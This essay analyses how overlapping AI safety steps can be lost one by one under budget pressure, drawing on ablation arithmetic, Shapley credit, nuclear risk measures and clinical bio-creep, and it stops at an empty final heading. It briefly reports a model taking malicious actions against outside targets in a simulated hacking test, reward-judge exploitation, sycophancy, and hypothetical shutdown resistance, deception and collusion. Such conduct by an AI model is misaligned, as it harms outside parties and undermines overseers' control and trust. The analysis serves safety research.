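# How redundant AI safety steps can be lost one at a time under cost pressure

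## What the safety ingredients are and how a developer could lose them all

Developers of large language models take several steps to keep a model from doing harm. They filter the text it learns from, train it to refuse harmful requests, test it before release, and place classifiers around it once customers can use it. Each of these is a safety ingredient, meaning a step in building or releasing a model that is intended to make its behaviour safer. The ingredients overlap, partly by design, which makes it hard to tell what any one of them contributes.

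Suppose a developer uses three safety steps: a data filter, refusal training, and a classifier that blocks harmful answers. An engineer removes the data filter, leaves the other two in, and runs the safety tests. The scores barely change, because refusal training and the classifier stop the harmful answers that the filter used to prevent. She puts the filter back and repeats the test without refusal training, then without only the classifier, and again the scores barely change. All three results are correct, but when the budget tightens, a manager reads them together and the company drops all three steps as unnecessary.

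A decent release test would probably catch such a blunt mistake. A slower version is more plausible, in which the company drops the filter this year and the refusal training next year. Each time, it compares the new model with the previous one, and a remaining safeguard still catches the failure. Removing the classifier should then show up in the tests, because no other safeguard is left, unless the tests lack the requests that matter or the company has cut the tests too. The full sequence is a hypothesis about AI development, with evidence for some parts and inference for others.

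### Where safety enters as a developer builds a model

Reflection released its first model, Beam, in 2026 and describes its safety work stage by stage in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its training recipe is a variant of the pipeline that Dung and Mai (2025) call predominant in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

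In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a vast body of text, which for Beam was 23.8 trillion tokens. The safety ingredient at this stage is data curation. Reflection removed duplicates so that the model would memorise less, and filtered out sexual and similar content and sensitive personal information. It left detection tailored to individual harms for future models. The deferral matters because one ingredient can back up another only against the same failure. For example, filtering out personal data can't replace training a model to refuse help with a weapon.

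The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. To produce the safety examples, Reflection gave a model its written safety policy along with a request, and had it draft several answers with their reasoning. A second model removed drafts that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection left the policy out of the training examples so that the trained model would have to reason its own way to a refusal. Staff built the set in rounds, attacking each version and adding the successful attacks to the next. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning data for the model that Reflection calls its alignment and safety teacher.

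Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RLHF the signal comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements. Developers now mix several signals. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a reward model based on human preferences working alongside a "critic", a model that grades answers against written rules. In Beam's safety tasks, a judge model gave a pass when the model refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one. These tasks had a fixed 5% weight in the training mix, with five harmful requests for every harmless one.

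Many RLHF recipes contain a further ingredient, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the usual form the developer trains the model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and β sets the price of that difference. The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of answers that people actually judged. Far away from them, training can find answers that score well and that no person would want. With β at zero, only the reward and the length of training limit how far the model moves. The penalty also steadies the training run, so an engineer could easily treat β as a tuning setting and never count it as a safety ingredient.

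Reflection finally merged its safety teacher with a second teacher trained for capability. Relative to the fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning had raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%, so a stage not usually considered a safety step can evidently undo part of one. The released Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's own conversational tests.

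Anyone who downloads Beam can run it without filters, so a closed model is a better example for the next layer. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 post on its GPT-6 Astra model, describes trained refusals with system-level classifiers on top, backed by offline abuse detection and threat disruption. OpenAI also monitors sessions in which Astra uses tools. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes this monitoring as an additional layer and the model's own alignment as the main protection.

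The last ingredient is pre-release testing. A test doesn't change the model, and it counts as a safety ingredient only because a bad result can stop a release. At Google, a group outside the development team runs these tests and withholds the individual prompts from the developers, and a governance council reviews the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's checks for direct misuse could block a launch, but its checks for hallucination and deception had mostly been used to track progress.

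### Removing one part and measuring what changes

An ablation is an experiment that removes a part of a system and measures what changes. OpenAI does something close to this when it tests a model with the outer safeguards switched off, as it did for the main safety results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Google tested its open models the same way, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). This approach is sound because a strong filter could otherwise hide a model's weaknesses. OpenAI's system card also states that the jailbreak results, which come from prompts written to get around the model's refusals, measure only one layer of the system's safeguards.

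A single-removal test is an ablation that takes out one ingredient and leaves the others in place. If the test finds no change, the ingredient may be useless. It may also be redundant, because another ingredient is enough to prevent the same failure. Or the test may be too easy to provoke the failure at all. The result is the same in all three cases, even though they call for different decisions.

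Some published figures are easy to misread. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports safety results for Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from successive training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate for the Instruct version was 3.0%. After two more stages, one training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and the other on rewards, it was 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate rose more, from 4.8% after fine-tuning to 9.8% at the end.

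These figures don't show whether the later stages could have brought the rate down from 39% by themselves, because the checkpoints differ in their data and objectives, and the comparison did not involve removing a stage and retraining the rest. The later stages may therefore be useful for safety, even though the figures alone make them look worthless or slightly harmful. If they could have lowered the rate by themselves, they were backups for the fine-tuning, and a developer who dropped the fine-tuning would depend on them entirely. An ingredient is the last backstop when it is the only one left that still prevents the failure.

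Defence in depth, an old principle in nuclear and other hazardous engineering, means stacking protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them. Dung and Mai define redundancy similarly, with each technique meant to be enough alone. A test that removes only one technique is therefore least informative about systems with well-designed redundancy.

### Why RLHF has worked better than expected

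Before the era of language models, writers on AI risk had reason to expect trouble from training on human approval. A system that maximises a measure of approval should learn to exploit the measure, for instance by misleading the people who give the scores. RLHF does rest on strong assumptions. Dung and Mai name two, that human raters can recognise good performance and that the reward model represents those raters faithfully. Yet at present levels of capability, RLHF has mostly produced models that do roughly what ordinary users want, although Dung and Mai cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* for the conclusion that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. There are several possible explanations for this limited success.

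One view is that models behave well because pretraining on human text teaches them so much about how considerate and honest people talk that a little feedback is enough to bring out that character. Dung and Mai give this view some support when they write that capabilities come mostly from pretraining and that alignment training elicits and streamlines them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, that discourse about AI causes "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". As the "(mis)" suggests, pretraining can also teach bad behaviour, since human text contains villains too. Dung and Mai cite work that traces broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning to "evil" personas that models had learned in pretraining.

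Another explanation is that developers have not optimised very hard. They stop early, penalise drift and refresh the reward model before the trained model can exploit the reward's flaws too heavily. Reflection's experience fits this, since the company collected new human labels every two weeks on the latest version's answers. It describes human judgement as its main defence against training that satisfies the reward but displeases people. When Reflection rewarded Beam for expressing the right degree of confidence, the model learned to exploit the judge's reliance on wording to measure confidence, and the team had to replace the reward. The kind of exploitation theorists feared does occur, but attentive engineers have so far kept it small.

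The simplest explanation is that the feedback works. If raters consistently reward harmless answers, training makes the model more likely to give such answers, even in response to requests that no rater saw.

These explanations are compatible, and more than one may describe a factor that is sufficient on its own. If so, experiments that remove one factor at a time would mislead both theorists and budget-holders. A good pretrained character would hold the model steady when the drift penalty was weakened, and careful feedback would repair the damage from training on less wholesome text, so both the penalty and the choice of text would look irrelevant. Every explanation would seem refuted, even if several were true. Nobody has yet settled which factors are responsible, so redundancy among safety ingredients is a realistic possibility.

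### The hypothesis as a chain

The hypothesis has four links, and the sections that follow take up the evidence for them:

1. The ingredients overlap, so that several of them each suffice to prevent the same failure.
2. Developers judge the ingredients singly, by removing one while the others stay.
3. Cost favours removal.
4. The loss stays hidden until conditions change.

Developers say openly that they layer their protections, so there is some overlap, but its extent is unclear, and efficiency measures can shrink it without anyone deciding to remove a layer. Reflection dropped from its safety reinforcement learning every task that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably, in order to focus the budget on unsolved cases. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the later stage gives no direct training on the dropped tasks, so any protection it adds there has to come from generalisation.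 Dung and Mai conclude, in an analysis they call exploratory, that RLHF and its cheaper variants share almost all of their failure modes. If so, ingredients that cover for one another on ordinary requests could all fail together for the same reason, known as a common-cause failure, and they would provide less redundancy than they appear to.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it often tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. In April of that year, it combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). OpenAI evaluated the combined model but had no launch test for sycophancy. The case is not an instance of the hypothesis, because OpenAI was adding changes rather than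 removing safety steps, but it does show that at a major developer, changes that look beneficial individually can be harmful together.

Developers are under pressure to remove safety measures because of the alignment tax, which is what they give up in capability, money, time or usefulness to make a model safer. Dung and Mai, who call it the safety tax, argue that the larger a measure's tax, the stronger the incentive to skip it. The tax varies between measures. RLHF makes a model pleasant to use, so developers would keep it through most rounds of budget cuts for commercial reasons alone. OpenAI says the monitoring it added for Astra uses significant computing power. A customer who never triggers that monitoring has little reason to value it.

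Part of the reason nobody would notice the loss in time is organisational. In her study of the *Challenger* disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept departures from a safety standard as normal because no disaster followed. The loss can also stay hidden simply because failures depend on circumstances that a test may not reproduce. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using it more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Still, a developer who tested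 only with the stricter wording would have seen almost nothing to worry about, and could have concluded that any safeguard behind the model was doing nothing.

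## Why removing one safeguard at a time understates what each contributes

The engineer in the opening example removed a data filter, refusal training and a classifier in turn and saw little change each time. Some arithmetic shows how far such results can fall short of what the safeguards do together. Suppose that each of the three misses 10% of dangerous cases, and that harm follows only when all three miss the same case. Suppose also that they are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. (A data filter shapes what the model learns and doesn't inspect requests, so giving it a miss rate is a simplification.)

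With all three safeguards in place, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the dangerous cases end in harm, which is 0.1%. With one removed the figure is 1%, with two removed it is 10%, and with all three removed it is 100%. If the company accepts any change that raises the harm rate by no more than 5 percentage points, each safeguard passes the test for removal when tested alone, because removing it raises the rate by only 0.9 points, from 0.1% to 1%.

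The safeguards together prevent harm in 99.9% of dangerous cases, but the three single-removal tests account for only 2.7 percentage points of that. In the remaining 97.2 points, at least two safeguards would have stopped the harm, so removing any one of them doesn't change the outcome.

### Old results and fresh ones

If the company tests each removal separately on the full system and relies on those three passes to drop all three safeguards, the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 100%. Each pass was correct for a system that still had the other two safeguards, but it stopped being good evidence once either of them was removed.

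Suppose instead that the engineer removes one safeguard and retests the reduced system before removing another. The harm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, which is within her tolerance. Removing a second safeguard raises the rate to 10%. That 9-point increase is well over the tolerance, so she puts the second safeguard back. The company ends up with two safeguards and a harm rate of 1%, which is ten times the original but far from a collapse in safety.

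Redundancy alone therefore doesn't cause a company to lose its safeguards one by one. The company must also either rely on old test results, from before it removed other safeguards, or retest in a flawed way. Reusing old results is tempting when a new test is expensive, and for refusal training a new test may mean training the model again. But a company that evaluates the final model before release, as OpenAI did with its combined GPT-4o update, has already avoided the simplest form of the mistake, which is to rely only on old results.

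### How retesting can fail

A test with too few cases may not reveal the rise. After the engineer removes one safeguard, the true harm rate is 1%, so a run of 100 dangerous cases has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of producing no harm. If that happened, she would record a tenfold increase in risk as no change. She would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

If removing another safeguard raises the harm rate to 10%, a test with a hundred cases would usually reveal the change, since about ten would fail. With only twenty cases, if the previous test had no failures and the tolerance allows one, the system would still pass about 39% of the time. A company could run thousands of safety test cases in total and still have only twenty for a particular kind of harm.

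Software testing offers a real example. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write many versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and kept only the versions that passed all 200 random test cases. The 48 surviving versions then failed an average of 387 times in a million further cases. A program with that failure rate would pass a 200-case screen about 93% of the time.

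But small tests cannot explain the loss of all three safeguards. Removing the last one raises the harm rate from 10% to 100%, which a handful of test cases would show. The last removal would pass only if the hazard were rare when the company ran its tests, or absent from them.

So far every case in the example has been dangerous, in the sense that harm follows unless a safeguard stops it. Suppose now that the current model, with no safeguards at all, misbehaves in only 2% of tests. The safeguards have little to do, and removing them one after another makes little difference:

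| Safeguards in place | Harm when every case is dangerous | Harm when the bare model misbehaves in 2% of tests | Harm when it misbehaves in 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.06% |
| Two | 1% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| One | 10% | 0.2% | 6% |
| None | 100% | 2% | 60% |

In the 2% column, the largest step is 1.8 points, so the system passes every retest. Comparing the final system with the original wouldn't help either, because the total change is just under 2 points. The company then trains a more capable model that misbehaves in 60% of tests, with no safeguards left to stop the harm. Three safeguards would have cut that to 0.06%, provided they worked as well on the new model as on the old one.

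If the company tests the new model properly, it will see the 60%, and the immediate result may be a delay rather than an accident. It must then rebuild three safeguards, probably under the same pressure that led it to drop them. If the new misbehaviour appears only in conditions the tests don't cover, customers will be the first to encounter it.

Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve for this kind of change. Their example is a model that resists being shut down. It is not yet clear whether current training methods will produce such resistance, but they argue that a developer would benefit from having an alternative method ready if it became a serious problem. Until then, testing the alternative on the current model would show almost no benefit.

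A company can also lose its protection by gradually weakening safeguards rather than removing them. It might loosen the classifier's threshold, remove some refusal examples, then loosen the threshold again, comparing each version only with the one before. With a 5-point tolerance, about twenty such steps could raise the harm rate from 0.1% to 100%, and every step would pass. Clinical-trial statisticians call a similar drift bio-creep, the loss of effectiveness that can build up when each new treatment only has to be about as good as the last. Comparing each version with the original would stop the drift early, but it would not help with a hazard that is still rare.

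### Giving redundant safeguards their due

By subtracting one harm rate from another, the engineer learns what she would lose today by removing one safeguard and nothing else. That is useful to know, but it is a poor measure of the safeguard's contribution. The same problem arises elsewhere in machine learning. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, a 2021 paper on explaining language models' predictions, gives a minimal example in which two parts of a model play an identical and critical role in a prediction, and either would be enough. Leave-one-out, that field's name for single removal, gives each part a value of zero.

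*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same effect in teams of AI agents. When the remaining agents can fully do the work of any missing agent, every agent's leave-one-out credit falls to zero. The researchers excluded redundant teams from their standard comparison partly for this reason, because the results would have reflected the weakness of leave-one-out more than the difficulty of the task.

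Both papers set leave-one-out against the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players who produce something together. To calculate it, add the parts one after another and note how much each contributes when it arrives. Repeat this for every possible order and take the average. Part i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts, including the empty set. Here s is the number of parts in S, n is the total number of parts, and v(S) is the protection that S provides.

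With two fully redundant safeguards, the one added first provides all the protection and the other adds nothing. Each is added first in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit. In the three-safeguard example, the first one added cuts the harm rate by 90 points, the second by 9 and the third by 0.9. Averaged over all orders, each safeguard gets credit for 33.3 points, compared with 0.9 under single removal, and the three credits add up to the full 99.9 points. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies this adding-up property as what distinguishes the Shapley value from closely related measures, including single removal.

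The formula also has a physical meaning, which Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip worked out for nuclear safety systems in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (1981). If interchangeable components fail in random order and nobody repairs them, a component's Shapley value is the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. If a company drops three interchangeable safeguards in an arbitrary order, each has a one-in-three chance of being the last one in place.

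Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip also define a measure that matches the single-removal test, which is the probability that breaking a working component changes the state of the system. They suggest this measure might interest a saboteur. It is 0.9% for one safeguard in the example. They also define it for groups of components, and it is 99.9% for all three safeguards together.

Calculating the Shapley value requires testing every combination of safeguards. Three safeguards have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, and each combination may need its own training run if the safeguards are applied during training. A quicker check is to test each safeguard alone and then test the full set with each one removed. For ten safeguards, that takes 22 configurations, including the full set and the empty one. In the example, a safeguard cuts harm by 90 points when it works alone, but removing it from the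 full set raises harm by only 0.9 points, and a gap that wide is a strong sign of redundancy.

A high Shapley value also doesn't mean that a safeguard is indispensable. If two safeguards are fully redundant, each gets half the credit, yet the company could drop either one without raising the harm rate as long as it kept the other. Shapley values can keep the company from treating both as worthless, but the company must still test the system that would remain after a removal.

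Nuclear engineers use a simpler correction and divide instead of subtracting. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined a feature's risk achievement worth as either the ratio or the difference between the risk when that feature has failed and the normal risk. In the worked example, the ratio is 1% divided by 0.1%, so each safeguard scores 10. The difference of 0.9 points looks negligible beside a 5-point tolerance, but the ratio shows that harm would become ten times as common. The ratio is still 10 when the bare model misbehaves in only 2% of tests, because losing a safeguard then raises the harm rate from 0.002% to 0.02%.

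Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018) show in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* that a safeguard's score, the risk without it divided by the risk with it, cannot exceed one divided by the safeguard's probability of failure. A safeguard that fails 10% of the time can therefore score at most 10. They use this limit to show when a system relies too heavily on a single protection. If a system's only safeguard fails 10% of the time, an engineer can halve the risk by adding a backup that fails half the time, or by improving the safeguard until it fails only 5% of the time. The overall risk is the same either way, but the safeguard scores 10 if it is given the backup and 20 if it is improved instead.

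The same reasoning applies to a company that replaces several safeguards with a single better one. A classifier that missed 0.1% of dangerous cases would match the harm rate of the original three. Its score would be 1,000, because harm would become a thousand times as common if the classifier stopped working.

Ratios also have drawbacks, since ten times a negligible risk may still be negligible and small risks are hard to measure. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 10,000 dangerous cases would produce only about ten failures. Engineers also usually calculate these scores one component at a time. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a group of components may matter to risk even when no single member does. Where possible, the committee preferred to calculate how the actual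 decision would change the overall risk. A developer following that advice would test the model it plans to release, with all the planned safeguard removals made, and compare it with the original.

### Safeguards that miss the same cases

Real safeguards are seldom fully independent. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that common-cause failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. An NRC report on modelling these failures groups components that have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because one cause could disable them all. When inspectors find a deficiency in one component, NRC analysts therefore also raise their estimate of the chance that its redundant counterparts will fail with it.

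Dung and Mai show why independence matters with an example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the techniques are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001. If they always fail together, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten add nothing.

Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss can have a large effect. Suppose that in the worked example a tenth of each safeguard's misses are cases that all three miss, perhaps requests in a language none of them handles well. The remaining misses are independent, and each safeguard still misses 10% overall.

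| Safeguards in place | Independent misses | A tenth of misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the three safeguards share a tenth of their failures, the full system's harm rate rises about elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%. Each safeguard's risk achievement worth falls from 10 to about 1.7, because the other two now make less difference to the cases that get through.

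Full overlap weakens part of the case against dropping safeguards. If all three miss exactly the same cases, the company can drop two of them without losing any protection. Its mistake was believing its harm rate was 0.1% when it was really 10%. The remaining safeguard still prevents 90% of the harm, and a retest would show this if the company tried to remove it, unless the hazard was rare at the time.

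Some of the clearest measurements of how much overlap to expect come from neighbouring fields. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating. The programmers' versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI-written versions and found the same pattern. Two or more of the AI-written versions failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

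Redundancy still helped despite the overlap. When Ron and colleagues had three versions vote on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 in a million. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 had no failures.

Safety ingredients may also share a specification. Reflection generated Beam's refusal examples from a written safety policy. If a developer also based its classifier and release tests on that policy, all three could miss a harm that the policy overlooked. This is an inference from the software experiment, which did not involve safety training.

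Experiments with AI judges are closer to safety work, because developers use such judges to screen training examples and to score refusals. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open another. Each of the 1,000 items had answers from 100 people, and the majority answer served as the correct one. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli estimates how many independent judges the panel is worth with the formula

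k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports somewhat less overlap in a panel of ten open-weight judges, which it found equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. The overlap may also grow, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. None of these figures measures the overlap between a model's refusal training and the classifier around it, but they make it unsafe to assume that two safeguards are independent merely because they use models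 from different companies.

Dung and Mai directly examine overlap among alignment techniques, through argument rather than experiment. Three of their seven techniques fit easily into current training methods: RLHF, a version of it that uses AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal activity, is also cheap to add. In debate, models argue opposing sides before a human judge, and in iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into pieces that weaker AI systems can handle. The last technique, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

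They check each technique against seven conditions that might defeat it. Five concern the AI systems themselves: extreme or sudden gains in capability, early deception by the model, collusion between systems, broad misbehaviour after narrow training, and good behaviour that does not carry over to new situations. The sixth is that judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. The last is that developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety.

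Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share many of these failure modes. For example, all but one could fail because good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. But they also find useful differences. Debate might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the debaters colluded, while representation engineering avoids the risk of collusion but might miss deception that began early in training. They call for more work on combining the two. Their analysis leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider different enough to be promising additional layers, so it cannot show how much a developer's whole set of safeguards overlaps.

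### Cost as a common cause

Unwillingness to pay differs from the other six conditions because it can remove a technique before any technical weakness matters. Dung and Mai apply it mainly to Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which they expect to reduce performance or require a lot of human labour. They exempt RLHF and other cheap techniques, so their analysis does not imply that cost pressure would remove every layer.

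That stronger possibility is an inference from how companies are organised. A data filter and a classifier may miss entirely different requests and still depend on the same budget. Suppose, for illustration, that the company in the worked example has a 2% chance of cutting all three independent safeguards at once. Its expected harm rate is then about 2.1%, compared with 0.1% if the safeguards were certain to stay. Almost all of the expected harm comes from the possible cut, so making the individual safeguards more accurate would barely reduce that rate.

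Companies are less likely to make such a complete cut because RLHF is commercially valuable. Cost pressure could instead change which safeguards remain. According to Dung and Mai, the cheapest training techniques share nearly all their failure modes, while the two techniques that avoid most of those failures are expensive. A company that chose by price would therefore tend to keep safeguards that fail together. It could have as many safeguards as before but a harm rate closer to that of a single one. Representation engineering is a partial exception, because Dung and Mai consider it cheap and expect it to fail in different circumstances from RLHF.

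## What clinical trials show about repeated "no worse than the last" tests

Doctors also give up some effectiveness for a lower price or fewer side effects, and medical researchers use non-inferiority trials to test whether the trade is acceptable. A new treatment passes if it is worse than the current one by no more than a margin set in advance. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes the margin as the efficacy people are willing to sacrifice for other benefits, such as safety, convenience or lower cost. These trials are increasingly common because many diseases already have a highly effective treatment that a new drug is unlikely to beat, and giving patients a placebo instead would be unethical.

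### How the losses could add up

Suppose that 50% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with the original drug, a benefit of 30 percentage points. Researchers allow a replacement to be up to 5 points worse, so they accept a cheaper drug with a 75% recovery rate. The next drug then only has to come within 5 points of 75%. After five replacements that each lose 5 points, the recovery rate is 55%. Every drug passed its test, but 25 of the original 30 points of benefit are gone. This happens because each new drug is compared with its predecessor instead of the original, a practice called a moving baseline.

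Researchers can instead require each new drug to keep a share of the previous drug's effect, typically at least half. The benefit then never reaches zero, but it can fall from 30 points to 15, then 7.5, then 3.75.

Both sums assume that every new drug is as weak as the rule allows and passes anyway, which is very unlikely in a well-run trial. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that fits the data, and accept the drug only if the whole range is inside the margin. A drug that is worse by the full margin passes about 2.5% of the time, so five in a row would pass about once in 100 million attempts. Drugs that lose only a point or two at each step pass more easily. An engineer who only checks whether the measured change is below her tolerance has much less protection, since a true loss equal to the tolerance would pass about half the time.

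Poor trials weaken this protection. A trial that can't distinguish a good treatment from a bad one will usually fail to show that a new drug is better, but it may succeed in showing that the drug is no worse, as *Through the looking glass*, a 2011 article on non-inferiority, points out. When patients switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups' results become more alike. Mo and colleagues report that if 10% of patients switch and researchers analyse patients by the treatment they were assigned, the chance of accepting a drug that is worse by the full margin can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

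### Simulating ten replacements in a row

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated sequences of trials to see how often the losses build up. Each sequence consisted of a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug followed by ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. Every trial had 500 patients in each arm and stopped after 100, 376 or 500 events, such as deaths or relapses. They ran 1,000 sequences for each combination of settings.

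They measured a drug's effect by its hazard ratio, the rate of events on placebo divided by the rate on the drug. The first drug had a true ratio of 1.5. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half the effect of the current standard, measured on a logarithmic scale. In symbols, the 95% confidence interval for

τ = θ_NS + ½ θ_SP

had to be entirely above zero. Here θ_SP is the standard drug's advantage over placebo, and θ_NS is the new drug's advantage over the standard, which is negative if the new drug is worse. The new drug's advantage over placebo is θ_NS + θ_SP, and requiring this to exceed half of θ_SP gives the rule.

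The rule is stricter than it sounds because θ_SP is uncertain. Everson-Stewart and Emerson applied it to a lung cancer trial that compared pemetrexed with an older drug, docetaxel. Pemetrexed would have had to do at least as well as docetaxel in the trial to show that it kept half of docetaxel's effect.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson drew the simulation's new drugs from nine pools, one for each combination of average hazard ratio (1.5, 1.36 or 1.17) and spread (small, medium or large). A new drug that passed became the standard for later trials if its estimated effect was larger than the current standard's. They counted a drug as ineffective if its true hazard ratio was 1.10 or less, and as harmful if the ratio was below 1. They recorded the percentage of sequences in which at least one such drug won approval.

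When each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, bio-creep was rare. With an average ratio of 1.36, a medium spread and 100 events per trial, an ineffective drug was approved in 0.6% of sequences and a harmful one in none. The standard drug's effect fluctuated more than it drifted, and its median hazard ratio was still 1.5 after the last trial. The results changed little when the simulated researchers chose as their comparator whichever approved drug gave an ineffective new drug the best chance of passing.

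The danger came from breaking the constancy assumption, which is that a drug works as well in the new trial as in earlier ones. Everson-Stewart and Emerson supposed that the drugs help only some patients, and let the share of those patients change between trials. In one version it varied at random around 77%, and in another it fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. The table shows the results for new drugs with an average ratio of 1.17 and a medium spread, the pool with the most approvals of ineffective drugs.

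| Share of patients the drugs can help | Ineffective drug approved, 100 events per trial | Ineffective drug approved, 500 events | Harmful drug approved, 100 events | Harmful drug approved, 500 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Varies at random | 13.3% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Falls steadily | 16.3% | 10.2% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Larger trials nearly solved the problem when the drugs' effects were constant, but they helped much less when the effects were falling. A larger trial measures the difference between the new drug and the standard more precisely, but it cannot show that the standard has become less effective, because the estimate of the standard's effect relative to placebo (θ_SP) still comes from the earlier trials. This resembles the engineer's mistake of relying on test results from a system that has since changed.

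Everson-Stewart and Emerson also found that, with a falling share and the average ratio of 1.36, ineffective drugs appeared late, typically around the ninth trial, and in sequences with many approvals. These sequences also tended to begin with an overestimate of the first drug's effect, which makes every later drug look better against placebo than it is.

### When each new version is a weaker copy of the last

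The finding that bio-creep is rare applies to new drugs from a fixed pool, which doesn't get worse as the standard changes. But a developer trimming a safety recipe starts each new version from the one before it. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated a similar case by centring the pool on the current standard, so that a weaker standard led to weaker candidates.

None of the 1,000 simulated sequences approved an ineffective drug when the new drugs came from a fixed pool and were closely alike and slightly weaker than the original. When the new drugs were instead slightly weaker than the current standard, 23.3% of sequences approved an ineffective drug and 12.7% approved a harmful one. These figures rose to 44.0% and 28.2% when the simulated researchers also ignored the uncertainty about the standard's effect. When the new drugs were on average as good as the current standard, only 0.2% of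 sequences approved an ineffective drug, as long as the statistics were done properly.

In all of these runs, the share of patients whom the drugs could help also fell. The runs therefore don't show how much damage repeated trimming would do if the drugs' effects were constant, and the reassuring results for constant effects don't settle that question either.

A count of ineffective drugs also leaves out drugs that still work but give patients meaningfully less benefit. Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015) are concerned with these drugs, and they designed the simulations in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* around preserving a set proportion of the effect. Failures are more common by that kind of standard. In the setting where Everson-Stewart and Emerson found an ineffective drug in only 0.6% of sequences, about 5% of all approved drugs kept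 less than half of the first drug's effect.

### What happened in real trials

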